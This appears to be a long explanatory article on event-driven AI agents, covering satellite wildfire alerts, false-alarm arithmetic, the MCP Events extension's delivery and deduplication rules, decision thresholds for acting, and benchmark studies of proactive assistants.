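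JPL's next project, FAME, uses one satellite's findings to direct another's camera, even if the satellites have different owners. JPL planned to have it on seven spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027. Two Open Cosmos satellites, including CogniSAT-6 (also called Hammer), are due to take part, according to *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* (Byrne, April 2026). Researchers at West Virginia University are testing a more drastic approach, in which satellites that detect a wildfire change position to see it more often, according to *AI-guided satellites could give firefighters a new view of spreading wildfires* (FireRescue1, 2026). All of these are experiments that fire services can't yet rely on.

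### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A follow-up image also helps with false alarms, which are a serious problem when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 image tiles a day and ten of them contain a real change. The detector finds 95% of real changes and wrongly flags 1% of unchanged tiles. That sounds accurate, but the two percentages apply to very different numbers of tiles:

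real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alerts that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

An agent that starts a response run for every alert would waste more than nine runs in ten. Finding more of the real changes would hardly help, because even if the detector found all ten, only 9.1% of its alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

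Suppose a second check, exactly as accurate as the first, examines each alert. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it passes 95% of the 9.5 real alerts and 1% of the 99.9 false ones, so nine in ten of the remaining alerts are real. However, the monitor now misses about one real change a day instead of one every two days.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. A steelworks or a gas flare is hot on every pass, so a second thermal satellite would probably confirm the first one's mistake. If half of the false alerts come from causes that fool both checks, the second check removes little more than the other half:

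| Checks | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Real changes missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Two checks, half of false alerts fool both | 9.0 | 50.4 | 15% | 1.0 |

A useful second check uses different evidence from the first, such as radar, a ground camera or a list of known industrial heat sources. According to NASA's *FIRMS FAQ*, superheated smoke plumes from a fire can also cause false detections at night. A daytime image might expose these.

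More than 35% of the images EO-1 took in response to alerts showed heat, over 100 times the rate for routine monitoring. The rest weren't all false alarms, because an eruption might have died down or cloud might have covered the crater by the time EO-1 arrived. Any second look from another satellite can miss a real event in this way, and it also adds hours to the reaction time. An agent can avoid some of that delay by preparing a response after the first alert and waiting for the second check before doing anything expensive.

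### Language-model agents and satellite data

The systems above can all find a fire without a language model. *Beyond detection* (Mousist, Delgado de Robles Martín and colleagues, 2026) adds several language models to an event-driven design for satellites. A small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, first examines an ordinary colour image and names any disaster the image may show. A wildfire or flood specialist starts only after that.

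The wildfire specialist runs three tools in a fixed order and passes the results to a language model, which summarises them. One tool compares two bands of short-wave infrared light:

hotspot index = (longer band − shorter band) / (longer band + shorter band)

Most surfaces reflect less in the longer band, but flames glow more strongly there, so a positive value suggests fire. Water can also give a positive value, so the tool excludes it. A final agent compares the specialist's report with the first model's prediction and decides whether to issue an alert.

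The researchers, from the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, tested the design on a ground copy of a computer now aboard the International Space Station. They used 27 pairs of optical and radar images and compared it with a design that always ran both specialists. It was 4.78 times as fast on average when there was no disaster and 1.3 times as fast when there was one. Since most scenes contain no disaster, the speedup in regular use should be closer to the larger figure.

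In one case the first model reported a wildfire on a mountainside, but the specialist's tools found no fire and the final agent rejected the alert. This second check uses infrared bands that the first model didn't receive. The first model had no special training on satellite images, and if it misses a fire, no specialist examines the scene. Mousist and colleagues didn't measure how often it misses fires, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. They also tried letting the specialists choose their own tools, but the agents repeated calls and sometimes got stuck in loops.

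Other research tests whether an agent can answer a person's question from satellite data. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives language models Earth-observation tools and introduces Earth-Bench, a test that measures both their steps and their final answers. The survey *Agentic AI in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes wildfire agents that combine satellite detections with weather and infrastructure data to simulate how a fire will spread and recommend where to send resources.

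*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the results of twelve such benchmarks and found that using the right tool often didn't lead to the right answer. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the correct tool in 67.7% of steps but answered only 9.8% of questions about optical images correctly. On DORA, a benchmark built from 45 disasters, the best agents trailed an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on tasks that took two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks that took eleven or more.

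When researchers gave three DORA agents the correct order of tools, accuracy rose by at most 4.4 points, so planning wasn't the main difficulty. A common error was to give a tool the wrong intermediate map, for instance by counting damaged buildings in an area that an earlier step hadn't identified as flooded. This suggests that a fixed sequence like the one in Mousist's specialists solves only part of the problem, and that the software should also set which output each tool receives.

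An agent that responds to disasters also has to recognise when the images don't show enough to answer a question, perhaps because smoke covers the area. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%. Many of the tested models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. But more accurate models weren't reliably better at rejecting unsolvable tasks, so higher scores wouldn't necessarily mean that current models reject more of them.

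Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports using agents only to assist analysts, such as by retrieving images and drafting maps for them to correct. They found no published study that had tested an agent by replaying past emergencies or by running it silently alongside analysts during a live event. Replaying past emergencies would be fairly easy, because public archives hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered.

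Existing services allow a simpler arrangement. FIRMS can email an alert when it detects a fire in a chosen area, and several commercial agents can start work when an email arrives. A forest manager could have the agent look up the wind forecast, nearby roads and recent satellite images, then prepare a briefing. FIRMS would still identify fires by conventional methods, and a person would choose how to respond.

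### Phones and smart glasses

A wearable device's camera drains the battery, and every image needs analysis. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for smart glasses that leaves on the sensors that need less power and processing, and uses them to decide how often to take a picture. The assistant offers help without being asked, such as bus times when the wearer nears a stop.

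ProAgent normally takes one image every 60 seconds. If the phone's sensors show that the wearer is moving or is near a shop, station or similar place, the interval drops to five seconds. A vision-language model examines each image and judges whether the wearer needs help. If so, fast sampling continues. Otherwise, the camera can return to the slow rate. The system then ignores repeats of the same cue for 20 seconds so that a long walk doesn't keep switching the camera back to the fast rate. An hour with 15 minutes of fast sampling produces 225 images, compared with 720 at the fast rate throughout.

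Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have welcomed help. Compared with other systems, ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate and its false detections were up to 20.5% lower. It increased hourly battery consumption by 4.2% on the phone and 12.1% on the glasses, compared with leaving them idle. The volunteers would accept help within a 2.8-minute window on average, so taking an image every minute is often sufficient.

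Yang and colleagues also removed parts of ProAgent to see how much each contributed. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by only 3.1% without the motion and location cues, but by 21.2% without the model's own judgement of whether to keep looking. Motion is a poor guide by itself because a person walking down a street and a person browsing in a shop both move, and usually only the shopper wants help. The full system still made mistakes, such as comparing prices on everyday items for someone who wanted this only for expensive ones.

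## Delivering events to the agent

After a monitor finds the regulator's recall notice, the news still has to reach the pharmacy's agent. The network can drop a message and either computer can crash, so the monitor and the agent need a way to recover without missing the notice or acting on it twice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now includes a common method for delivering events to agents. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP *server* is a program that gives access to a source such as a mailbox or a stock database, and the agent's software contains a *client* that sends it requests. Shapiro (2026) points out in *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* that, until recently, an agent using MCP learned of a change only when it next called a tool, if at all.

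The Events Extension, an optional addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a client subscribe to events. Its proposal, SEP-3415, is dated 5 October 2026 and is now marked Final in MCP's list of proposals. Alexander (2026) drafted an earlier design in *MCP Events* in February and revised it in April. Both designs offer polling, an open stream and webhooks. The detailed rules below come from Alexander's draft, and the final extension may differ on any of them.

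The extension can also still change. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* explains that a first accepted proposal normally moves an extension into beta, where breaking changes are still possible, and a second makes it stable. Extensions are off until developers turn them on.

### Three delivery modes

An MCP server publishes a list of the event types it can report, with the delivery modes available for each and any settings that narrow the results, such as incident severity. Alexander made no mode compulsory, so a client that can't use any of the modes offered for an event type can't subscribe to it.

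With polling, the client sends the name of the event it wants and a *cursor*, which marks its place in the sequence of events. The server returns any later events, a new cursor and a suggested wait before the next poll, which is 30 seconds in Alexander's email example. The first poll has an empty cursor, which means "start from now", so the server returns no old events. Each poll contains everything the server needs to answer it, so the server doesn't have to store anything about the client between polls.

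With an open stream, the client makes one long-lasting request and the server keeps adding events to its reply. Silence could mean nothing has happened or the connection has failed, so the server sends a short keep-alive message at least every 30 seconds. If nothing arrives for about a minute, the client reconnects and sends its last cursor.

With webhooks, the client registers an address and the server posts each event to it. The subscription expires after a set time, 30 minutes in one of Alexander's examples, unless the client renews it. If the hospital retires an agent without cancelling its subscription, the server stops sending events within half an hour. The address can belong to a separate receiver that stays on, stores events and passes them to the agent, for example when the agent runs on a laptop.

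| Mode | What the client stores | What the server must store | What happens if the client disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Its subscriptions and a cursor for each | Nothing between polls | The polls stop |
| Open stream | Its subscriptions and a cursor for each | The subscriptions, while the connection is open | The connection closes and the subscriptions end |
| Webhook | Its subscriptions, a cursor and a secret for each, and the renewal times | Each subscription's settings, address and secret, until it expires | The subscriptions expire |

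Products have started with webhooks. OpenAI's *MCP Events* is a guide to event subscriptions and webhook delivery for developers connecting their servers to ChatGPT. Shapiro's team at Sanity, a content-management company, connected ChatGPT to a test shop's database and had it watch an outfit for a shopper on a budget. When the price of a blouse rose from $148 to $248, ChatGPT reported that the outfit was now over budget. Smithery, which connects agents to MCP servers, has a preview version that implements only the webhook part of the proposal.

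Shapiro's team also wanted an agent to notice when a person opened a product's page in the editing software, so it could wait for them to finish typing. A stream suits this because the agent needs quick, continuous updates. The team found no MCP client that supported streaming, so they added streaming to Pi, an open-source agent program.

### Polling without running the model

In Alexander's design, ordinary software does the polling and the model runs only when events arrive. A client that polls every 30 seconds does so 2,880 times a day, but if the regulator posts one notice that day, the model runs once. An agent that relies on a heartbeat every 30 minutes runs its model 48 times a day and finds the notice 15 minutes late on average.

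The MCP server may have to poll too. For Alexander's server software, the developer must supply one function that checks the source for changes since a given cursor. By default, the software runs this function in a loop to supply its streams and webhooks. A server for the regulator's ordinary web page would work this way, much like Parallel's Monitor.

Running the model for every event is impractical when events are very frequent. In *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026), a reader wanted agents to monitor up to 1,000 sampled requests a second from a busy online service. The model would have no time to reason, and the events would soon exceed the amount of text it can read at once. The reader suggested having a small program collect the events, calculate error rates over the last few minutes, and start the agent only if a rate passed a limit. In the reader's example, the agent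 receives one summary of 250,000 requests, with an error rate of 4.3% for a new checkout page and 0.9% for the old one.

### Cursors, identifiers and signatures

A cursor lets the client catch up on events it missed. The client recognises repeats by their *event identifier*, a label that stays the same each time the server sends the event. Alexander recommends using the source's own identifier, such as the number of a recall notice, when there is one. The same notice then has the same identifier even if it arrives by two routes.

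A cursor works only while the server can still find the events that come after it. Gmail, for example, keeps a numbered history of changes, so a server can use Gmail's number as the cursor and recover missed events after a restart. Other sources send each event once and offer no history. For these, the server keeps recent events in memory, perhaps for ten minutes, and loses them if it restarts.

If the cursor is no longer valid, the server returns an error. Alexander advises the client to start again from the present, but this skips everything that happened since the last event it received. The pharmacy could miss a recall this way, so its software should also read the regulator's page directly.

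Webhooks need protection against forgery, because anyone who discovers the pharmacy's webhook address could post a fake recall. When the client subscribes, the server therefore returns a secret and later uses it to sign each delivery:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + "." + body)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a secret and a message into a short code, which serves as a signature. The receiver calculates the code and rejects the delivery if the result doesn't match the signature sent with it. An attacker without the secret can't produce a valid signature or change the message undetected. The receiver should also reject anything more than five minutes old, so that an attacker can't record a genuine delivery and send it again the next day. A valid signature doesn't make the contents safe, since a genuine email can contain hostile instructions.

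If the first event arrives before the client has the secret, the receiver should return a temporary error so that the server retries a little later.

### One notice, two deliveries and a restart

Suppose the regulator publishes notice 118 at 9:10, and an MCP server finds it a minute later. The server sends the notice to the hospital's receiver, with the identifier "notice-118" and a new cursor. The receiver checks the signature, saves the notice to disk and sends an acknowledgement, but a network fault stops it from reaching the server.

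The server can't detect whether the notice or the acknowledgement was lost, so it has to send the notice again. The second copy has a new timestamp and signature but the same identifier. The receiver finds "notice-118" in its records, discards the copy and sends another acknowledgement. The server receives this one and stops resending the notice.

Alexander says the receiver should acknowledge an event only after saving it or passing it on, because if it acknowledged the event first and then crashed, the server would not send it again.

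Meanwhile, the agent has started its response run. It checks the shelves and drafts an order for 50 vials of a replacement antibiotic. At 9:15 the hospital's computer restarts before the software records that the run is finished. After the restart, the software finds notice 118 still marked as unfinished and starts the agent again. Unless something prevents it, the agent will draft a second order and the pharmacist will find both.

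The receiver's check for duplicates doesn't help here, because the notice entered the system only once and the hospital's own software repeated it.

The MCP server can lose its list of webhook subscriptions when it restarts. Suppose this happens at 9:05, before the notice appears. At 9:11 the server finds the notice but has nowhere to send it. The client renews its subscription at 9:25 and supplies the cursor it saved after notice 117. The server creates a new subscription, finds notice 118 in the regulator's archive and sends it, about 14 minutes late. If the regulator kept no archive, the notice would never arrive.

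A shorter expiry time would reduce the delay because the client would renew more often. If the client renews every 30 minutes, a server restart can delay an event by up to 30 minutes. Renewing every five minutes cuts the maximum delay to five minutes but requires six times as many renewal requests.

### Making the response safe to repeat

In *at-least-once* delivery, the sender repeats an event until it receives an acknowledgement, so duplicates are possible, whereas *at-most-once* delivery never repeats an event and can lose it. Alexander's design provides at-least-once delivery if the source keeps a history and the client resumes from its last cursor. The agent's software must handle the duplicates itself to act on each event exactly once.

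The usual solution is to make each action *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The pharmacy's software could give the draft order the reference "notice-118" and have the ordering system reject a second order with that reference. If a notice affects two medicines, the reference must also include the medicine, or the system will reject the order for the second one.

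Ordinary software, rather than the model, should create the reference. A model may write a different order on its second run, perhaps for 40 vials instead of 50, so the ordering system couldn't recognise the duplicate by comparing the two orders.

Some actions offer no such check. Many email systems, for example, will send the same briefing twice. If the software records the briefing as sent just before sending it, a crash between the two steps means that no briefing goes out. If it records the briefing afterwards, a crash between the steps may cause it to send two. Two briefings about a recall are clearly better than none, but if a crash interrupts a payment, it would be safer to stop and have a person check whether the payment went through.

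### Late and out-of-order events

Events in one subscription arrive in the order the server produces them when the agent uses polling or a stream. Webhooks can arrive in a different order because the server retries each failed delivery separately. Suppose notice 118 recalls batches A, B and C, and notice 119 corrects it because batch C is safe. If the first delivery of 118 fails, the correction arrives first. An agent that follows each notice as it arrives would then take batch C off the shelves.

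Sorting events by timestamp works only once both notices have arrived. The agent does better to treat an event as a signal to check the source. Alexander recommends sending just enough to identify an event and judge its urgency, and having the agent fetch the rest with a tool. If the pharmacy's agent begins each run by reading the regulator's current notices, it will see the correction whichever notice arrives first.

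Reading the current notices also helps when events arrive late. An agent that was offline all weekend may receive dozens of events on Monday morning, some of which no longer matter. A polling client can limit how many events it receives at a time, but Alexander's draft sets no such limit for a stream, so a client that reconnects may receive the whole backlog at once.

The draft's webhook rules also allow an event to be lost. Suppose notice 119 arrives while 118 is still waiting to be retried, and the client saves the cursor that came with 119. If the server then restarts, it loses its retry list. At the next renewal the client requests events after 119, so it never receives 118. A server could prevent this by never sending a cursor ahead of its oldest unacknowledged event, but in the April revision it no longer tracks delivery progress. The pharmacy could detect lost notices by checking for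 gaps in the notice numbers and comparing its records with the regulator's list once a day.

Alexander chose not to guarantee more because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects to many systems, each with its own rules about order and repetition. A single guarantee for all of them would be either too weak to be useful or too hard to provide. The charter of the MCP working group on tasks and events is more ambitious and calls for defined ordering guarantees across every type of connection.

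### Notifications and requests for input

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not rule out events, although it stops servers from sending clients unprompted requests. Under SEP-2260, *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a server may request text from the client's model, information from the user or the locations of shared files only while it is handling a request from the client.

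The rule exists partly because people understand a question better when it follows from something they have just done, and partly because servers no longer need a permanent connection for questions that might come at any time. The change probably affected very few developers, since a search of GitHub found only one program that sent such requests independently. The proposal's author had written that program for a contrived example.

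An event notification is a different kind of message because it doesn't require an answer. In Alexander's design, the server also delivers events only after the client has polled, asked to open a stream or registered a webhook address. These events are therefore compatible with the rule. Shapiro describes SEP-3415 as built on the July version, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap that followed the July release makes events from servers a priority.

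The rule limits what a server can do after it reports an event. The regulator's server can report a recall, but it can't then ask the pharmacist which ward has the drug. If the agent then calls an ordering tool on another server, that server may need a delivery address. According to the July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), the server now replies that it needs more input, and the client gets the address and repeats the call with it included. Under the older method, the call stayed open while the user answered, and network equipment could cut it off if the user took too long.

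The July version's core protocol also has a simpler notification stream for changes such as a new tool or an updated document, but the stream keeps no record of past notifications. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python library warns that the server doesn't queue changes while a client is disconnected, so the client has to reconnect and fetch the current state. The library doesn't reconnect automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*.

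A server can still use this stream for alerts if it stores them elsewhere. In Intel's *MCP Subscription Reference*, the notification contains only the address of a list of alerts, and the client uses a cursor to read the new entries. If a notification is lost, the client will still find the alert the next time it reads the list.

### Progress on a task the agent started

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another. It also uses webhooks, but for updates on that work. The pharmacy's agent might ask a wholesaler's agent to find 50 vials of a replacement antibiotic, and give it a webhook address. The wholesaler's agent can then send a *push notification* to that address when the task finishes, fails or needs more information.

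The pharmacy's agent has an identifier for this task, so if no update arrives, it can request the task's current status. For a recall it has not been notified of, it can only check whether anything has happened since its last cursor. This makes a missed A2A notification easier to recover from than a missed outside event. A subscription to recalls also needs an expiry date because it has no natural end, whereas A2A updates stop when the task ends.

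MCP has a Tasks extension for long-running work, in which the client polls for progress. A reader of Alexander's draft suggested using Tasks for work the client started and Events for changes that began elsewhere. A draft proposal from LucaButBoring (2026) would combine the two by letting a task send intermediate results through an event stream, which the server would close when the task ended.

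## Deciding whether an event deserves a response

When notice 118 reaches the pharmacy's computer, the software has to decide whether to start the agent. The notice may name a medicine that the hospital buys under another brand, or a strength that it stopped stocking last year, so the software can usually only estimate the probability that the notice deserves a response. It also needs a rule for how high that probability must be to start the agent.

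### The threshold for acting

Suppose that responding to an event that deserves it is worth B more than doing nothing, and that a false alarm costs C. If p is the probability that a response is justified, responding gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. The agent should respond when the gain exceeds the loss:

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

For a possible recall, a justified briefing might have a benefit of 9 and a needless one a harm of 1. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so the agent should brief the pharmacist even about some notices that are probably irrelevant. If telephoning the chief pharmacist at home about a small price rise has a benefit of 1 when she wants to know and a harm of 4 when she doesn't, the threshold is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

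Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the pharmacist can set the threshold by saying how many needless briefings she would accept to avoid missing one recall, without putting a monetary value on a missed recall. If she would accept nine, the threshold is 10%, and if she would accept 99, it is 1%. The satellite detector described earlier, whose alerts were real 8.7% of the time, would fall just short of a 10% threshold.

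The rule comes from decision theory. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied it to software that offers help without being asked. His test program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. Each time the user opened a message, a small text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time and filled in a draft appointment.

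Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wants help and when the user doesn't. B is the difference that acting makes when the user wants help, and C is the difference when the user doesn't. Both depend on the circumstances. The threshold is higher when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help.

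LookOut could also ask the user first. Suppose that ordering a replacement drug has a value of 10 if the hospital needs it and −10 if it doesn't. Asking the pharmacist first has a value of only 8 if the hospital needs the drug, because asking causes a delay, and −1 if it doesn't. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the hospital needs the drug is below 1/9 (11%), order without asking if it is above 9/11 (82%), and ask if it is in between.

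Several of Horvitz's twelve principles reduce the harm mistakes do. Users should be able to dismiss unwanted help easily, and when the right action is uncertain, a program should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't determine the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Reducing the harm of a mistaken action also lowers the threshold for acting, so an agent that only drafts an order can reasonably act on weaker evidence than one that sends it.

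### When waiting is better

The threshold compares acting now with never acting, but an agent can often wait. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unasked, points out that an agent that stays silent can still act later, when it has more information.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a notice affects the hospital, with B = 9 and C = 1 as before. Briefing the pharmacist now is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. In an hour, the manufacturer will publish the batch numbers, which will show whether the hospital is affected, and a justified briefing will still be worth 7. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the agent should wait, even though 20% is above the 10% threshold. If the delay reduced the value of a justified briefing to 3, waiting would be worth only 0.6, and the agent should brief the pharmacist now.

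Tang and colleagues add that a fixed threshold on the probability that help is needed isn't always the best rule. Two events can be equally likely to deserve help, but the agent may have a good response ready for one and a poor or risky response for the other.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually measure how well a decider works by its precision and recall, and by F1, which combines them:

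precision = justified responses / all responses

recall = justified responses / all events that deserved a response

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If either precision or recall is very low, F1 is low too. But F1 treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad, and they seldom are. Suppose two deciders each face 100 events that deserve a response, among many that don't:

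| | Eager decider | Cautious decider |
|---|---|---|
| Justified responses | 90 | 60 |
| Missed events | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 50 | 0 |
| Precision | 64% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 75% | 75% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1 | 140 | 360 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 4 | 210 | 40 |

The eager and cautious deciders have the same F1, but the eager one is much better for recalls and the cautious one for late-night calls about prices.

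Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a decider scores a random event that deserves a response higher than a random event that doesn't. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect decider gets 1.

### Rules, small models and language models

Instead of a fixed list of medicines or a large language model, the pharmacy could use a small trained model to make the decision. It can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down and costs less to run on every event than a large language model, but it needs training examples labeled with the right answers.

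*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares all three kinds on a single task. The assistant in the study follows the text of a conversation and can offer a hint of one to three words at each pause, such as a name the user is trying to remember. Of 28,058 pauses, 12% called for a hint.

| Decider | F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a text classifier trained for the task | 0.81 |
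| Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model trained for the task | 0.80 |
| Statistical formula using 21 surface features, such as punctuation | 0.35 |
| General language model with instructions and four examples | 0.19 |
| General language model with instructions only | 0.14 |

The general model scored slightly worse than offering a hint at every pause, which would score about 0.21. Talukder and Haque tested it on only 2,000 of the pauses, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large for the smaller sample to explain. The model had probably not learned which pauses are labeled as moments for help in this dataset.

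The trained deciders' scores may also overstate their ability. A language model wrote the conversations and chose the moments that called for a hint, so the deciders may have learned patterns specific to that model. On recordings of real meetings, a trained decider reached an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.829 for a simple baseline that used only observable facts about the meeting.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. For each of six models, Talukder and Haque found the threshold at which the model would interrupt 2% of the pauses that needed no hint. The highest threshold was more than three times the lowest. One small model's F1 score fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale when it used another model's threshold. If the pharmacy changes its model, it should test the threshold again on past notices.

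Some designs combine the approaches. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a model monitors a computer screen and estimates the probability of events such as an error message or a new dialog box. Fixed rules then compare these probabilities with thresholds to decide whether to interrupt or wake the agent. In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026), a language model assesses every event and recommends whether to step in, but a separate controller makes the final decision. Both designs let developers change the policy without retraining the model.

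An agent can also be right to respond but do so too late. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tested models that watch first-person video and step in when needed. Depending on the model family, 67% to 93% of correct interventions started late, typically by 1 to 3.5 seconds. The models that caught more of the relevant moments also raised more false alarms.

### An early test of unrequested help

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark for agents that offer help to people working at a computer. They recorded people's activity during coding, writing and everyday tasks, and took 233 test events from the recordings. They used a language model to generate another 6,790 events for training. After each event, the agent either suggests a task or stays silent.

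A separate model predicts whether the user would accept the suggestion. Lu and colleagues trained it on human decisions, and its predictions matched the majority of three annotators on 92% of 120 test cases.

The models of the time offered help far too often. GPT-4o had 98% recall but only 48% precision, so users would have rejected more than half of its suggestions. GPT-4o mini had 100% recall and 35% precision, and offered help even when the user was only switching between programs. Training Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on the generated events raised its F1 from 60.7% to 66.5%, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.6%.

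The high recall figures in the published results are weak evidence that agents help when needed, because an event seems to count as missed only if the agent stays silent. A useless suggestion to someone who needed help lowers precision but not recall, so an agent can get perfect recall by always suggesting something.

### A small graph model as the trigger

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark to test a much smaller model for deciding when to act. The model represents the user's activity as a graph, a network of points joined by links. Each event is a point, and so is each *entity* it involves, such as a file, program, web address or search query.

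Suppose the user opens `email_filter.py` in a code editor. Fixed text rules add points to the graph for the file and the editor, and two more for the categories "Python file" and "code". Links connect all four points to the event, and another link connects the event to the one before it. If the user returns to the file ten minutes later, the new event links to the file's existing point, so the model can connect the two visits without working out from the text that they concern the same file.

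Each point starts as a list of numbers that represents its text and type. For an event, the list also represents the time since the previous event. Every point then updates its numbers in three rounds using those of its neighbours, and training determines how much weight each neighbour gets. Information about an earlier event can therefore reach the current one through a file they share.

The model then predicts how likely the current event is to deserve help and how relevant each of the event's entities is. If the probability is at least 50%, a language model receives the last five events and up to 20 of the entities with their relevance scores, and writes a suggestion.

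The graph model has 1.16 million trainable parameters and uses an existing text encoder with another 109 million that stay fixed. It took 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Liu and colleagues also trained two language models to answer yes or no to each event. The larger, Qwen3-8B, took 79 milliseconds on the server and 1.2 seconds on the laptop.

The graph model was also better at recognising events that required a suggestion, with an AUC of 0.738. The better of the two yes-or-no language models, Qwen3-0.6B, reached 0.668, and a simple rule based on the verb in the event's description reached 0.585. Another version of Qwen3-0.6B wrote a full suggestion for each event, or left it blank to stay silent. It took almost four seconds per event and its AUC was 0.505, about the same as guessing.

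Liu and colleagues then used the same graph model with 14 language models. F1 rose for all of them, by 16.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 46.0 for Qwen3-8B.

### Where the 16.7 points came from

Better timing explains only a small part of the gain. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed or replaced:

| Set-up | Mean F1 across 14 language models |
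|---|---|
| Benchmark's original prompt, no graph model | 57.3 |
| New writing instructions, no graph model | 61.3 |
| Graph model's trigger, but random entities | 65.4 |
| Graph model's entities, but a suggestion after every event | 70.7 |
| Full system | 74.0 |

Restoring the trigger adds only 3.2 points over running the language model on every event, while supplying the right entities adds 8.6 points over supplying random ones. So the graph model helped more by selecting what the language model wrote about than by deciding when to run it. Part of the gain also comes from the prompt. The version with new writing instructions but no graph model lacked three worked examples that the full system had, so the graph model may not account for all of the 12.7-point difference between them.

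The result also depends on the measure. With Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, F1 rose from 74.4% to 79.9%, but accuracy, the share of events the system handled correctly, stayed at about 72%.

The trigger activated the language model for about 81% of test events (92% of those with an identifiable entity and 59% of the rest), although only about 24% of all test events clearly required a suggestion. A likely reason is that 88% of the training events were labeled as deserving help. Liu and colleagues gave these labels less weight during training, but the reduction was evidently too small to make the trigger selective.

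In most monitoring, by contrast, few events need a response. If the pharmacy's trigger fired on four in five notices, it would filter out too few of them to be useful. The pharmacy would need to train the model on its own notices, or at least set a much higher threshold.

Choosing that threshold would be difficult because the formula C/(B + C) requires a *calibrated* probability, meaning that about 80% of the events that score 80% should deserve a response. The graph model's scores were off by 34 percentage points on average, and by 23 points after a correction. If the pharmacist decided on a threshold of 10%, entering 10% in the software therefore wouldn't produce the behaviour she wanted.

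All the F1 figures rely on Lu's automated judge, which could share a bias with the system, such as a preference for suggestions that name a file. The 14 comparisons also use the same trigger and the same small set of test events, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments.

The study shows that a small model can make the wake decision better and much faster than trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the largest models. When GPT-5.4 had the new writing instructions and decided itself when to speak, its F1 was only 2.8 points below the full system's.

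### Keeping track of someone's plans

An agent may also have to notice that a new event changes something it already knows. In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (July 2026) tested this with a benchmark in which an agent keeps a person's timetable up to date by reading their chat messages. At each step the agent receives the new messages from several chats and can add, change or delete an entry, or do nothing.

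Because the right timetable is known, the benchmark doesn't need a judge to guess whether the user would have liked a suggestion. It uses a model only to compare descriptions of places, such as "Room 305" and "the third-floor conference room".

The language models acted too often. When no change was needed, GPT-5.1 made one anyway 24% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 96.5% of the time. DeepSeek missed needed changes 21.9% of the time. Prompting DeepSeek to first reason about whether a response was necessary cut its rate of unnecessary changes to 26.5% according to the results table, or 40.8% according to the text.

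GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events right in every detail but produced a completely correct timetable in only 26.7% of cases. People managed 90.5%. A timetable is correct only if every event in it is correct, so a few mistakes can make many timetables wrong.

Many of the errors involved things that the messages implied but didn't state. GPT-5.1 failed to update the list of participants after a message asking to "invite the same people". When a user wrote that he would no longer attend an activity, the model removed his name from the participants but left the activity in his timetable. In a set of such failures, adding a reminder to update the timetable raised the model's recall from 56% to 88%, which suggests that it could work out the right updates but had failed to detect that they were needed.

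The pharmacy's agent could make similar mistakes. A notice might extend an earlier recall to "all remaining batches" without listing them, or withdraw a warning without using the word "withdrawn". The agent would have to work out which earlier notice the new one referred to and what the change meant for this hospital.

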